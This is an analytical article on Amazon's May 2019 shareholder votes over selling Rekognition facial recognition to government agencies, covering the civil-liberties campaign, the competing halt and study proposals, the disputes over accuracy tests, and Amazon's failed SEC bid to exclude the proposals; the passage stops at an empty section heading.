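# The May 2019 Amazon shareholder votes on selling Rekognition facial recognition to governments

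## Rekognition and the campaign against its sale to governments

Amazon Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses photographs and video and can compare and search faces. On 22 May 2019, at Amazon's annual meeting in Seattle, shareholders voted on two proposals about its sale to governments. Item 6, the halt proposal, asked the board to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies unless independent evidence showed that the technology did not contribute to rights violations. Item 7, the study proposal, asked only for an independent study of the risks. Both were non-binding, and shareholders rejected them, with 2.4% of the vote for the halt proposal and 27.5% for the study proposal. Civil-liberties groups had started the campaign against these sales a year earlier. A handful of investors, most of them congregations of Catholic sisters, then brought it to a shareholder vote.

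### What the service does and who in government used it

Amazon sells Rekognition through its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company unveiled it in late 2016 and marketed it for public safety as well as for detecting offensive content and identifying celebrities, Reuters reported in *Civil rights groups warn Amazon about government use of facial recognition* (2018).

In outline, a police agency using Rekognition uploads its collection of photos to Amazon's servers, where the software indexes the faces. An officer can then submit a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera. The service compares that face with the stored ones and returns possible matches, each with a similarity score. A setting called the confidence threshold fixes the minimum score at which the software reports a match. Raising it reduces false matches but causes the software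 to miss more true ones. At any setting, someone still has to judge how reliable the possible matches are.

Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, moved 300,000 mugshots into Amazon's cloud within days of Rekognition's launch, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). A search took four to five seconds and returned up to five ranked matches with a similarity above 50 percent. The oldest photos dated from 2001, and indexing the whole set took about three days, as Biometric Update reported in *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. The county paid about $700 to load its first big batch and about $7 a month for all its searches after that, according to the Daily Herald. Some police agencies already searched state or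 FBI databases with software from contractors such as NEC and IDEMIA, but Amazon made facial recognition cheaper and easier to use.

It is hard to say whether the searches worked well, because deputies did not have to record them in arrest reports. Deputy Jeff Talbot said the office searched only its own booking photos and confirmed every match by another method, as Police Magazine reported in *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018).

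Police in Orlando, Florida, tried a more ambitious use, finding faces in live video. Amazon promised the city free consulting to build a trial system and described searching for "people of interest" in footage from cameras all over the city, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. Its *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) drew on emails and marketing material it had collected. The police ended their first test in June 2018, as Chappell (2018) reported in *Orlando Police End Test Of Amazon's Real-Time Facial 'Rekognition' System*. They started again two weeks later. The new test used only designated city-owned cameras and the photos of seven police volunteers, according to i360Gov. An AWS employee had told the department in February of "positive hits, and some missed faces", in an email that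 Biometric Update quoted in *Documents suggest Orlando Police facial recognition pilot training and communication inadequate*.

The FBI began a pilot of Rekognition in early 2018 to sift surveillance video. Christine Halvorsen, a deputy assistant director for counterterrorism, gave the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which agents worked around the clock for three weeks to trace the gunman's movements through video. Halvorsen estimated at an AWS conference that Rekognition could have done this in 24 hours. The FBI did not answer questions about the pilot for Route Fifty's *The FBI Is Trying Amazon's Facial-Recognition Software* (2019).

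Amazon pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained emails about a June 2018 meeting at a California office of the consultancy McKinsey. It published its findings that October in The Daily Beast, in an article titled *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*. After the meeting, an Amazon salesperson offered ICE a workshop and listed Rekognition's video analysis among the topics. Amazon confirmed that it had discussed Rekognition with ICE. ICE said that public procurement data showed no contract.

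The known list of government users is short and possibly incomplete. In early 2019, Amazon's customer page named only one police agency, Washington County, and no federal clients, Route Fifty noted. The ACLU did not know how many governments had bought the service, and campaigners complained that Amazon would not tell Congress either.

### From records requests to open letters

The campaign began with public-records requests, which ACLU branches in California, Oregon and Florida filed after learning that Amazon listed Orlando and Washington County as customers. After a six-month investigation, the branches released the results on 22 May 2018 with an ACLU press release, *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*.

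The emails show that Amazon worked more closely with its police customers than an ordinary software seller would. Its staff solved technical problems for Washington County, advised on deployment and asked for ideas for new features. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement to see Amazon's product plans, and later cited that agreement to withhold documents from the ACLU. The ACLU had also asked both places for any record of a public discussion before they acquired the service, and for any rules on its use, but neither place produced any.

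On the same day, the ACLU, five of its affiliates and 35 other organisations wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. Human Rights Watch (2018), one of the signatories, published the text. The groups told Amazon to "take Rekognition off the table for governments" and set no conditions for resuming sales. They objected that a government could use a working system to follow immigrants, pick protesters out of body-camera footage and keep watch on neighbourhoods that the police already watched too much. They did not complain about its accuracy.

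In *Fiduciary Oversight* (2018), a letter to Bezos dated 15 June 2018, 19 Amazon shareholders asked the company to halt the expansion, further development and marketing of Rekognition to all governments until the board had shown that it was overseeing the product and had put safeguards in place. The signatories included fund managers such as Domini Impact Investments and Walden Asset Management, several religious investors including the Maryknoll Sisters, and Harrington Investments. They raised civil rights and sales to authoritarian governments, but as owners they also wrote about the share price, citing Facebook as a company whose value had suffered once the social harm became clear.

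The investors offered limited evidence for their concerns. They cited a study of face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and a police trial in South Wales in which 2,451 of 2,685 matches were false alarms. They gave no error rate for Rekognition itself. The ACLU provided one in July, from a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. By coincidence, the Amazon salesperson's follow-up email to ICE has the same date as the investors' letter.

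The ACLU of Washington delivered the investors' letter to Amazon on 18 June, with more than 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, according to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). Amazon defended the tool by saying that police had used it to find abducted people and missing children, as Detrick (2018) reported in *First the ACLU Asked Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Tech*.

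Amazon employees wrote to Bezos that same week. They asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, to stop hosting Palantir (a data-analysis firm whose software ICE relied on) and other partners that enabled ICE, and to disclose which police agencies used Amazon's services and how. Just over 100 people had signed when Business Insider printed the text. By October more than 450 had signed, all anonymously, according to The Daily Beast. The employees rejected the investors' framing, writing that "focusing solely on shareholder value is a race to the bottom." Six months later, the halt proposal cited these employees as a risk to shareholder value.

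On 15 January 2019 a coalition that had grown to more than 85 groups repeated the original demand in a letter that Human Rights Watch (2019) published. The groups could now cite the FBI pilot, the talks with ICE, and the December announcement by Google, a competitor, that it would not sell a facial recognition product until it had dealt with the dangers. Some of the new signatories were investors: Harrington Investments, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, and the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment. By then, all three had also turned to shareholder proposals.

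### Why ask for a vote that binds nobody

A shareholder proposal is a request that a qualifying shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs when a company must include a proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the meeting, and when it may leave the proposal out. The proxy statement also gives the board's advice on how to vote on each proposal. Amazon's *Proxy Statement* (2019) is dated 11 April, and anyone who held shares on 28 March could vote. Proposals of the kind filed at Amazon are advisory, so the board may decline to act even if a majority backs them.

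Investors file proposals partly because many never reach a vote, an outcome the filers prefer. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a coalition of some 300 religious and other investors. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2019) reports that 41% of its members' filings that year went to a vote and 39% ended in an agreement with the company. The agreements suggest that filing a proposal gets managers to negotiate, though the percentage does not measure how much the companies conceded.

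ICCR's *Shareholders to present slate of proposals at Amazon annual meeting* quotes a November 2018 letter to Amazon from 114 investors with more than $2.6 trillion under management. They wrote that the company "purposefully avoided constructive and substantive dialogue with its shareholders", which often left them no option but to file proposals. Michael Connor runs Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder pressure on technology and media companies. In Nextgov's *Amazon Shareholders Move to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Tech to Government Agencies*, he described three ways the Rekognition filing could go. Amazon could satisfy the filers, who would then withdraw the proposal; do nothing and let the vote happen; or fight the filing at the SEC. Amazon chose to fight and lost. In April 2019, an SEC official told its lawyers that the staff saw no reason to reconsider their refusal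 to let Amazon exclude the proposal (Murphy, 2019).

Unlike an open letter, a shareholder vote also reaches the managers of the large institutions that own much of a company like Amazon, because they must take a position on a ballot item or at least abstain. Connor was counting on this when he urged "large institutional shareholders" to press the company and vote their shares, in Open MIC's *A Win for Shareholders in Effort to Halt Sales*. This approach depends on getting a proposal onto the ballot, which has since become less certain. In 2026 a group of investors called for votes against four Amazon directors because the company had decided on its own to exclude new shareholder proposals, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors*.

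### Two filings in December 2018

Two groups of shareholders separately filed proposals on Rekognition that December. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic congregation, were the lead filer of the proposal to halt sales. Their four co-filers were the Maryknoll Sisters, the Sisters of St. Francis of Philadelphia, the Sisters of St. Francis Charitable Trust and Azzad Asset Management. Open MIC organised the filing, and the Tri-State Coalition, to which the Brentwood sisters belong, represented them. Together the filers managed $1.32 billion, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Press Amazon to Stop Selling Racially Biased Surveillance Tech to Government*. That was small compared with Amazon's value, and they could not win with their own shares alone.

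The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood filed their resolution because of immigration policy. ICCR announced it on 18 December as one of six aimed at companies whose government contracts supported the Trump administration's "zero-tolerance" policy at the border. ICCR's *Corporate Support for Trump's Zero Tolerance Immigration Policy Prompts Shareholder Resolutions* (2018) lists the other recipients as two private prison operators, two banks and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Sister Patricia Mahoney of the Brentwood congregation said that they had filed because Amazon had pitched the technology to ICE and tried it out with police departments without fully assessing its effect on human rights. The sisters wanted that assessment done before any sales. Their *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), filed with the SEC to win votes, described this both as a ban subject to the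 board's evaluation and as "pausing to assess risk". A ban and a pause are not quite the same, and the length of the pause would depend on what the board found.

The shareholder proposal, *Risks of Sales of Facial Recognition Software* (2019), presents the campaign's concerns as issues for investors to vote on. It quotes the coalition's May 2018 letter and describes the protest by 450 employees as "a talent and retention risk".

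John Harrington, president of Harrington Investments, filed the study proposal. According to Biometric Update, Harrington wanted the board to commission independent research into Rekognition's risks in the United States, the risks of selling it to authoritarian governments, and the financial or operational risks that came with both. Sales could continue during the research. In a statement that Connor delivered at the annual meeting, Harrington Investments accused management and the board of failing in their duty of oversight by inadequately assessing the risks. In remarks that Open MIC published, Harrington also expressed fear that Amazon would help spread the intimidation of "people of color, immigrants, and democracy advocates throughout the world".

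In their June 2018 letter, investors had demanded both a halt in sales and board oversight. The Maryknoll Sisters and Harrington Investments both signed the letter, but in December they put their names to different proposals, one that kept the halt and one that dropped it. There is no sign that they quarreled, and according to ICCR, Mahoney asked shareholders to vote for both proposals.

The ACLU filed neither proposal. It had obtained the records, organised the coalition and the petition, and delivered the investors' letter to Amazon, and it publicly supported the halt proposal when the filers announced it on 17 January 2019. In a comment from the ACLU (2019), Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington called it a wake-up call for Amazon's leadership, but added that Amazon should protect people harmed by such surveillance without its board or shareholders having to step in. Narayan also repeated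 the ACLU's demand that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to governments, with no exception for a favourable finding by the board.

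## The arguments for a halt, for a study and for neither

### What each proposal asked

Both proposals appear in full in Amazon's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019), each with the board's reply. Under the halt proposal, directors could allow sales to government agencies only if they evaluated the technology with independent evidence and concluded that it played no part in any violation of people's civil or human rights, whether actual or only potential. The filers recommended that directors consult civil-rights advocates and technology experts about the effect on people of colour, immigrants and activists, and about possible sales to repressive governments. The proposal applied to every government agency, not just the police, but did not restrict sales to private customers. It set no deadline and did not require the board to publish its evaluation.

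Amazon listed this on the ballot as a proposal "requesting a ban on government use of certain technologies". The title omits the condition and any mention of facial recognition, and it describes a limit on Amazon's sales as a limit on government use. But the word "ban" is fairer than it looks, because directors would have had to rule out *potential* violations, and it is hard to think of evidence that could do that for any tool of police investigation. A shareholder could therefore reasonably have expected the halt to be permanent in practice.

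Harrington wanted the results of the independent study by 1 September 2019, a little over three months after the meeting. Amazon could keep the cost reasonable and withhold proprietary or legally privileged information, and it would not have to act on the findings. Harrington's questions about civil rights and authoritarian governments nearly match those the sisters recommended, so the two groups differed mainly over what Amazon should do until it had answers.

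### The case for a halt

In their rebuttal to the board, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood and their co-filers argued that Rekognition must be evaluated before it is sold because a surveillance system's harm may be irreversible. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which they traced to the United Nations' 1992 Rio agreement on sustainable development. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to Rekognition, this means Amazon must show that the service will not violate anyone's rights before selling it, even if critics cannot show that it already has.

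The filers worried about errors and quoted Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, who warned that a false alert from a body camera could lead an officer to draw a weapon on an innocent person. But they did not think better software would solve the problem, because the more fundamental question for them was whether anyone should deploy a technology that makes government surveillance ubiquitous. People may stay away from a protest or a place of worship if they expect the police to identify them there, and a more accurate system gives them more reason to expect it.

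The filers also told investors that the sales carried financial, reputational, regulatory, legal and staffing risks. They argued that customers trust Amazon with their data and that distrust of Rekognition could spread to products such as the Alexa voice assistant and Ring doorbell cameras. Lawmakers in Massachusetts, Washington State and San Francisco had introduced bills to ban government use of facial recognition. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that people suing under the state's biometric privacy law need to prove only a technical violation, not an actual injury. On staffing, the filers cited the employees' protest and a survey in which 92% of 2016 graduates said it was important that an employer show social responsibility.

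This financial case is the weakest part of the rebuttal. The filers estimated neither what Rekognition earned nor what the controversy had cost. They pointed out that Amazon had fallen in a 2019 reputation poll and had lost a deal for a new headquarters in New York, but they conceded that Rekognition was not the main issue there. The closest they came to a measured loss was a study of a company in another industry, Energy Transfer Partners, whose shares underperformed amid the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's opposition to its Dakota Access Pipeline. AWS had revenue of $25.6 billion in 2018, and Amazon had argued at the SEC that the issue was insignificant to its business. If so, a pause would have cost shareholders little, at least in the short run, which is arguably a better financial argument for the halt than any the filers made.

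The filers' comparison of Amazon with its competitors was stronger. Google was holding back its own general-purpose facial recognition product, and Microsoft had just refused to sell the technology to a California police agency on human-rights grounds. The charters of Amazon's three board committees did not mention human rights or ethics. The filers found that only one director, the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, had a background that might help in judging the technology.

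They also had new support from at least 25 artificial-intelligence researchers, some of them at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, who called on Amazon in April 2019 to stop selling the technology to law enforcement (Metz and Singer, 2019, *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. They objected that "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*. The researchers' demand differed somewhat from the halt proposal's, because they objected to sales in the absence of law, whereas the proposal would have let Amazon's own directors decide when sales could resume.

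### The case for a study

Harrington asked shareholders to judge only whether the directors had shown that they had looked into Rekognition's possible harms, not whether the product was harmful. He saw "little evidence" that the board had rigorously assessed the financial risks from the threat to privacy and human rights. In his view, directors' duty of care, their legal obligation to inform themselves properly before deciding, covered any surveillance product that raised significant civil-rights concerns.

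The halt proposal contained some of the best evidence for this complaint. In July 2018 a reporter asked the Amazon executive Teresa Carlson whether the company had drawn any red lines for defence work. "We have not drawn any lines there", she replied, adding that Amazon supported law enforcement, defence and intelligence agencies "unwaveringly". That answer would be surprising after a rigorous review, though it does not prove that directors had never discussed Rekognition.

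Like the investors' letter of June 2018, Harrington's proposal cited Facebook as a warning, this time for its failures over content and privacy: "it could happen to Amazon." The comparison shows that a technology company can neglect a privacy problem until it becomes a financial one, but not that Rekognition was a problem of similar size. Facebook's main business depended on its users' data, while sales of facial recognition to governments were a sideline for Amazon, and Harrington gave no figures for either company. But a shareholder who doubted the comparison could still vote for the study, since one of the study's tasks was to estimate the financial risk.

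Supporters of the halt objected to a study alone because sales would continue while the experts worked. The board could also easily satisfy Harrington's proposal without changing anything.

### The case for neither

The board answered both proposals with almost the same text. It argued mainly that "new technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse", since people can misuse laptops, phones and cameras too. In more than two years of use, the board wrote, Rekognition had helped non-profit, advocacy and government groups rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. A halt would give up such benefits to prevent harms that nobody had reported to Amazon. The board did not say how many people the service had helped to find, or how many of those cases involved government agencies. The non-profits could have kept using Rekognition under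 the halt proposal.

The board also argued that Amazon kept control after a sale. Rekognition runs only on Amazon's servers, and customers use it under a contract that includes the AWS Acceptable Use Policy, which prohibits uses that are illegal or that violate others' rights. If a police department broke the policy, Amazon could end its access, which may be much harder for a firm that gives customers a copy of its software. The sisters answered with a case in which a Mexico-based news site had left 540 million records on Facebook users exposed on Amazon's servers. Security researchers reportedly emailed Amazon about it for many months without a reply. The case did not involve facial recognition, but it is relevant to whether Amazon acts on the reports it receives.

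The board pointed to guidelines it thought police should follow, which Michael Punke, AWS's vice president for global public policy, had published in February 2019. In *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, Punke proposed that users obey existing law, that a person review any match before police act on it, and that police use a 99% confidence threshold. He also proposed that police regularly publish reports on their use of the technology and that signs be posted where cameras use it. Punke offered these guidelines to lawmakers and supported national legislation. The sisters took that support as an admission that the law did not yet protect people, and concluded that Amazon should not sell Rekognition to governments until it did.

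Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the humanitarian case against a halt more forcefully than Amazon's board. Smith also wanted regulation, but thought that refusing every government customer "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. One of his examples was a police search for 5,000 missing children in New Delhi, though local reports and the Delhi High Court questioned how well that project worked. Microsoft chose among government customers, turning down a California agency that wanted to scan faces at every traffic stop and approving a deal with a prison. No proposal before Amazon's shareholders called for this case-by-case approach.

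The board added one short argument against the study. It wrote that Harrington, by asking about technology that "may" threaten rights or that someone could use "unfairly", had set a standard that "no technology, from automobiles to television, could satisfy", and that a report on such "hypothetical and speculative concerns" would waste resources. The argument is misdirected, because Harrington had asked about the *extent* of the danger, and a study can find that it is small. Only the halt proposal set a standard that Rekognition had to meet before sales could resume, and the board did not use the argument against that proposal.

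### What the accuracy tests measured

The ACLU tested Rekognition on matching identities, the task that police use it for (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). It loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into the service and searched them for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. That implies a false-match rate of roughly 10% for members of colour and 4% for white members, but the first figure is based on only about 11 people.

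The test counted false matches at a single threshold. It did not measure how often Rekognition correctly identifies a person whose photo is in the collection, or how many of the 28 false matches an officer would have caught by comparing the two photos.

Amazon objected to the test's confidence threshold, which was the default of 80%. Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that this was good enough for general purposes but not for police work. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported that Amazon repeated the test at 99% on a collection 30 times larger and got no misidentifications. The ACLU did not tell Route Fifty whether it would retest at a higher setting. Wood also suggested, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a database of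 mugshots might have skewed the results, although Rekognition's best-known police customer searched mugshots.

Amazon had also changed its advice on the confidence threshold. In June 2017, Amazon and Washington County jointly published instructions for searching arrest photos with the threshold at 85%, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Amazon's first response to the test recommended at least 95%, and Wood raised that to 99% a day later.

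The board relied on a larger internal test. Amazon compared photos from parliamentary websites with a public collection of a million faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold, Wood wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. This result is meaningful because a million faces offer many chances for a lookalike. But Wood did not report how many true matches the software missed at that threshold. One slide from the Washington County Sheriff's Office showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have rejected. Official portraits are also likely to be clearer than stills from a shop camera.

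No neutral body had checked the claim either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that evaluates these algorithms, had tested 127 systems from 44 companies, but Amazon had declined to submit Rekognition. The company said the test did not suit its cloud-based design. A NIST official replied that this had not stopped other companies with similar systems, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. Amazon said it was redesigning parts of the service so that NIST could test it. Years later, Amazon defended its recommended threshold by citing a third party that had repeated the Congress test in May 2020.

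*Actionable Auditing*, the January 2019 audit by Raji and Buolamwini from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether companies improve after researchers publicly name their products as biased. It measured how well the products classified gender, which is a different feature from face matching. A gender classifier guesses whether a photo shows a man or a woman, without comparing it with any other photo. The software could call a woman a man and still match two photos of her correctly, so the error rate for gender classification cannot be used to estimate the error rate for matching.

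VentureBeat reported that Rekognition mistook women for men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, while Microsoft's product made the second error 1.5% of the time. Wood replied that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon tested the updated version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Wood also said that facial analysis, which includes gender classification, and facial recognition use completely different technology. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, agreed, compared the two to "apple trees and apple sauce" and faulted journalists for confusing them.

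The researchers who wrote to Amazon in April rejected this separation. They argued that many specialists see the two tasks as closely related and that developers can train facial-analysis models on facial-recognition data, so bias in one "is cause for concern in the other". Joy Buolamwini, the audit's co-author, added that some customers keep using older versions and that the software can be wrong even when it reports a high confidence score. Classification can also cause harm itself. On the day of the shareholder vote, Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, told a House committee that police could use software that detects skin type or other traits to profile people.

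Wood was right that the audit did not measure false matches, but it gave a reason to check whether Rekognition's matching was worse for some groups, as did the ACLU's small test. A follow-up audit, *Saving Face* (2020), gives some support to both sides. Amazon's gap between the best- and worst-served groups in gender classification had shrunk to half a percentage point, but large gaps remained on other tasks across the audited companies. *Saving Face* therefore suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders publicly test. That favours a broad independent study over relying on Amazon's internal tests.

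### What an absence of reports can show

The board wrote that AWS had "not received a single report" of Rekognition being used in the harmful way the filers described. How much this proves depends on whether anyone would have known to complain. Washington County's deputies logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, but a public-records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned facial recognition. Detective Robert Rookhuyzen said of suspects, "We want them to keep guessing." Someone deputies questioned because of a false match might never learn that software had suggested their name.

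Amazon was not well placed to find out either. It would not say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. In a later statement for Harrington's proposal, Connor said the company had acknowledged that it did not audit Rekognition customers.

The sheriff's office told Gizmodo in early 2019, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Adzima, who built the office's search tool, had removed the confidence scores and made the tool return five faces every time, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong. If the person in a photo had never been booked into the county jail, all five faces were wrong. Amazon's finding of no false matches at a 99% threshold does not apply to these searches, and even the ACLU's 80% threshold was stricter. Deputies could also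 search with artists' sketches. Amazon permitted this but expected reviewers to pay close attention to the confidence score of any match, which the deputies could not see.

The office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Its training slides warned deputies with an example in which the system had returned a photo of a white man for a mugshot of O.J. Simpson. Deputies and public defenders said that nobody had yet challenged an arrest over a mistaken match, and Gizmodo found no evidence of abuse. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, worried that an officer who already has a name from the computer will look for evidence to support it, which could lead to errors even if the officer follows every rule.

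Amazon praised the sheriff's office and said the two had worked together on best practices, including "the proper use of confidence levels". It also told Gizmodo that a police force that ignored the 99% threshold was not using Rekognition irresponsibly. A department could therefore ignore the setting on which Amazon based its defence of the product's accuracy, and Amazon would have no grounds to cut off its access.

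## Amazon's attempt to keep the proposals off the ballot

Amazon first tried to leave both proposals out of the proxy statement in which its board later answered them. Its lawyers asked SEC staff to accept the omission on three grounds. Staff refused, and six days later they refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

### How a company asks to leave a proposal out

Under Rule 14a-8, a company must include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement unless one of thirteen exclusions applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Targets Rule 14a-8 and Proxy Mechanics in Pair of New Proposals* (2026). In 2019, a company that wanted to use an exclusion sent a no-action request to the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement. It also sent a copy to the shareholder, who could respond. Staff read both sides' letters and told the company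 whether they agreed that it had grounds to omit the proposal. If they agreed, they said they would not recommend enforcement action.

The SEC attached a notice to these replies, including one from Bates and Envall (2019), stating that they "reflect only informal views" and that only a court can decide whether a company must include a proposal. A company could therefore still leave out a proposal after an unfavorable reply, but it would risk an enforcement case or a lawsuit. Shareholders could also sue if the reply went against them, though suing costs far more than writing a letter.

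Ronald Mueller of the law firm Gibson Dunn & Crutcher wrote on Amazon's behalf, and Sanford Lewis, a Massachusetts lawyer, replied for both the sisters' group and Harrington.

### Was Rekognition too small to matter?

Amazon's first ground was economic relevance. A company may omit a proposal about operations that make up less than 5% each of its total assets, net earnings and gross sales, but only if the proposal is "not otherwise significantly related to the company's business." According to *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech* (Nelson, 2019), Amazon argued that Rekognition was just one of 165 AWS services and fell below all three thresholds. It added that the filers themselves described the misuse as merely "potential".

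Amazon was almost certainly right about the size of Rekognition's sales. If AWS's 2018 revenue of $25.6 billion had come equally from 165 services, each would have earned about $155 million. Five percent of AWS's revenue alone was nearly $1.3 billion, and the test applied to the whole company's sales.

Lewis cited a figure of $23 billion in reply. A passage quoted by Compliance Week shows that this was the estimated revenue of AWS as a whole, although Nelson took it as an estimate of what facial recognition could reach. The figure therefore did not show that Rekognition passed the 5% tests. Lewis had a better argument on the remaining condition, that the proposal not be significant to the business in some other way. Like the filers in their rebuttal, he warned that distrust of Rekognition could spread to other Amazon products, so the service could do Amazon a lot of damage even if it brought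 in little revenue.

Staff had historically rejected this ground if a company did any business connected with the issue, however small, as Amazon acknowledged in another request that season. A November 2017 staff bulletin gave companies a better chance by putting more weight on a proposal's significance to the business. It also allowed for social or ethical issues that had a significant effect on the company, the kind of effect Lewis described.

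Staff told Amazon that they were "unable to conclude" that the proposals were not otherwise significantly related to its business. They found only that Amazon had not shown Rekognition to be unimportant to its finances, without finding that it was important.

### Was it a matter for management?

Amazon also relied on the exclusion for ordinary business, which leaves day-to-day decisions to managers and directors. In 1998 the SEC explained that some tasks are "so fundamental to management's ability to run a company" that shareholders cannot practically oversee them, as quoted in correspondence published by the SEC (2026). Deciding which products to sell is normally one of those tasks. But the SEC makes an exception for proposals that focus on a policy issue significant enough to go beyond daily management, if the issue is closely enough connected to the company.

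Amazon said this connection was missing because the proposals concerned only what customers might do with Rekognition, and customers who misused it would be breaking their agreements with Amazon. This argument assumes that every use the filers feared would break those agreements, but the campaigners also objected to surveillance that might be legal. Amazon also argued that Congress should decide policy on facial recognition.

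Lewis answered that the public controversy had already taken Rekognition beyond ordinary business, and he criticised what he called Amazon's "break-then-fix" business model. He also argued that Amazon could hardly treat facial recognition as a routine matter while calling for national legislation on it.

Lewis also pointed out that Amazon had not supplied its board's opinion on whether the issue was significant, which staff guidance invited but did not require. An opinion might not have changed the outcome. When Amazon tried to exclude a proposal for a report on food waste, it described a board committee's conclusions, and Bates (2019) still refused the request. JLens, the investor network behind that proposal, had called Amazon's account of the committee's reasoning cursory.

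On Rekognition, staff sided with Lewis. "In our view, the Proposals transcend ordinary business matters", they wrote, as quoted by Compliance Week.

### Were the two proposals the same?

Amazon's last argument, duplication, applied only to Harrington's proposal. A company that receives two proposals that are substantially the same may omit the later one if it prints the earlier one. The sisters' proposal had arrived first, and Amazon said it would print that one if its other arguments failed.

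Lewis replied that the sisters were asking for a prohibition and Harrington for disclosure. Staff agreed that the proposals were not duplicates. A shareholder could sensibly want answers without wanting sales to stop in the meantime, although Amazon's argument was understandable because the two texts overlapped so much. If Amazon had won on this ground alone, the study proposal, which went on to win far more votes, would have been left off the ballot, and such a shareholder could have voted only on the halt.

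### Two refusals by staff, none by the Commission

SEC staff sent their first refusal on 28 March 2019. Amazon asked them to reconsider the next day, a step that Dastin and Kerber (2019) described as unusual. Lewis responded on 2 April, and on 3 April Murphy (2019), an associate director at the SEC, wrote to Mueller that staff had found no basis for changing their position. Amazon's proxy statement, dated 11 April, included both proposals.

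Amazon's request for review by the full Commission never reached the commissioners, although many accounts say the Commission made the decision. SEC rules let staff pass a dispute up to the commissioners if it involves "matters of substantial importance" and the issues are "novel or highly complex". Murphy wrote that staff had applied this standard and decided not to present Amazon's request. Open MIC announced that Amazon had appealed to the "full SEC commission" and that the request "was denied". In the same announcement, Mary Beth Gallagher of the Tri-State Coalition said "the Commission agreed with our view". The Register's *SEC says no to Amazon bid to stop shareholders voting* (2019) also reported an SEC ruling, which makes an informal staff view sound more binding than it was. Harrington correctly credited "the SEC staff".

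In a more serious mistake, Compliance Week attributed to SEC staff a passage that almost certainly came from Lewis. It said that the controversy threatened the trust between Amazon and its customers, and that the company's product plans and patent applications put it "on a collision course" with concerns about privacy and surveillance. Biometric Update's *SEC ruling sets up potential legal clash between Amazon and shareholders* repeated these words as part of the SEC's decision. Nelson's summary of the correspondence attributes the main points of the passage to the proponents, including the $23 billion, the missing board opinion and the damage to other products. The passage is also unlike the staff's replies on the food-waste proposal and another Amazon proposal that season, which give each conclusion in a sentence or two and do not discuss the company's products.

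SEC staff decided that Amazon had not justified leaving the proposals out, so its shareholders could vote on them. Staff did judge that the issue went beyond ordinary business, but an issue can be significant even if the critics are wrong about the facts. They did not examine whether Rekognition misidentified people, whether police had misused it, or whether Amazon should stop selling it. Their decision was much narrower than the quotations, which, if genuine, would mean that a federal agency had endorsed much of the financial case against Rekognition.

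### The broader proposals that Amazon could omit

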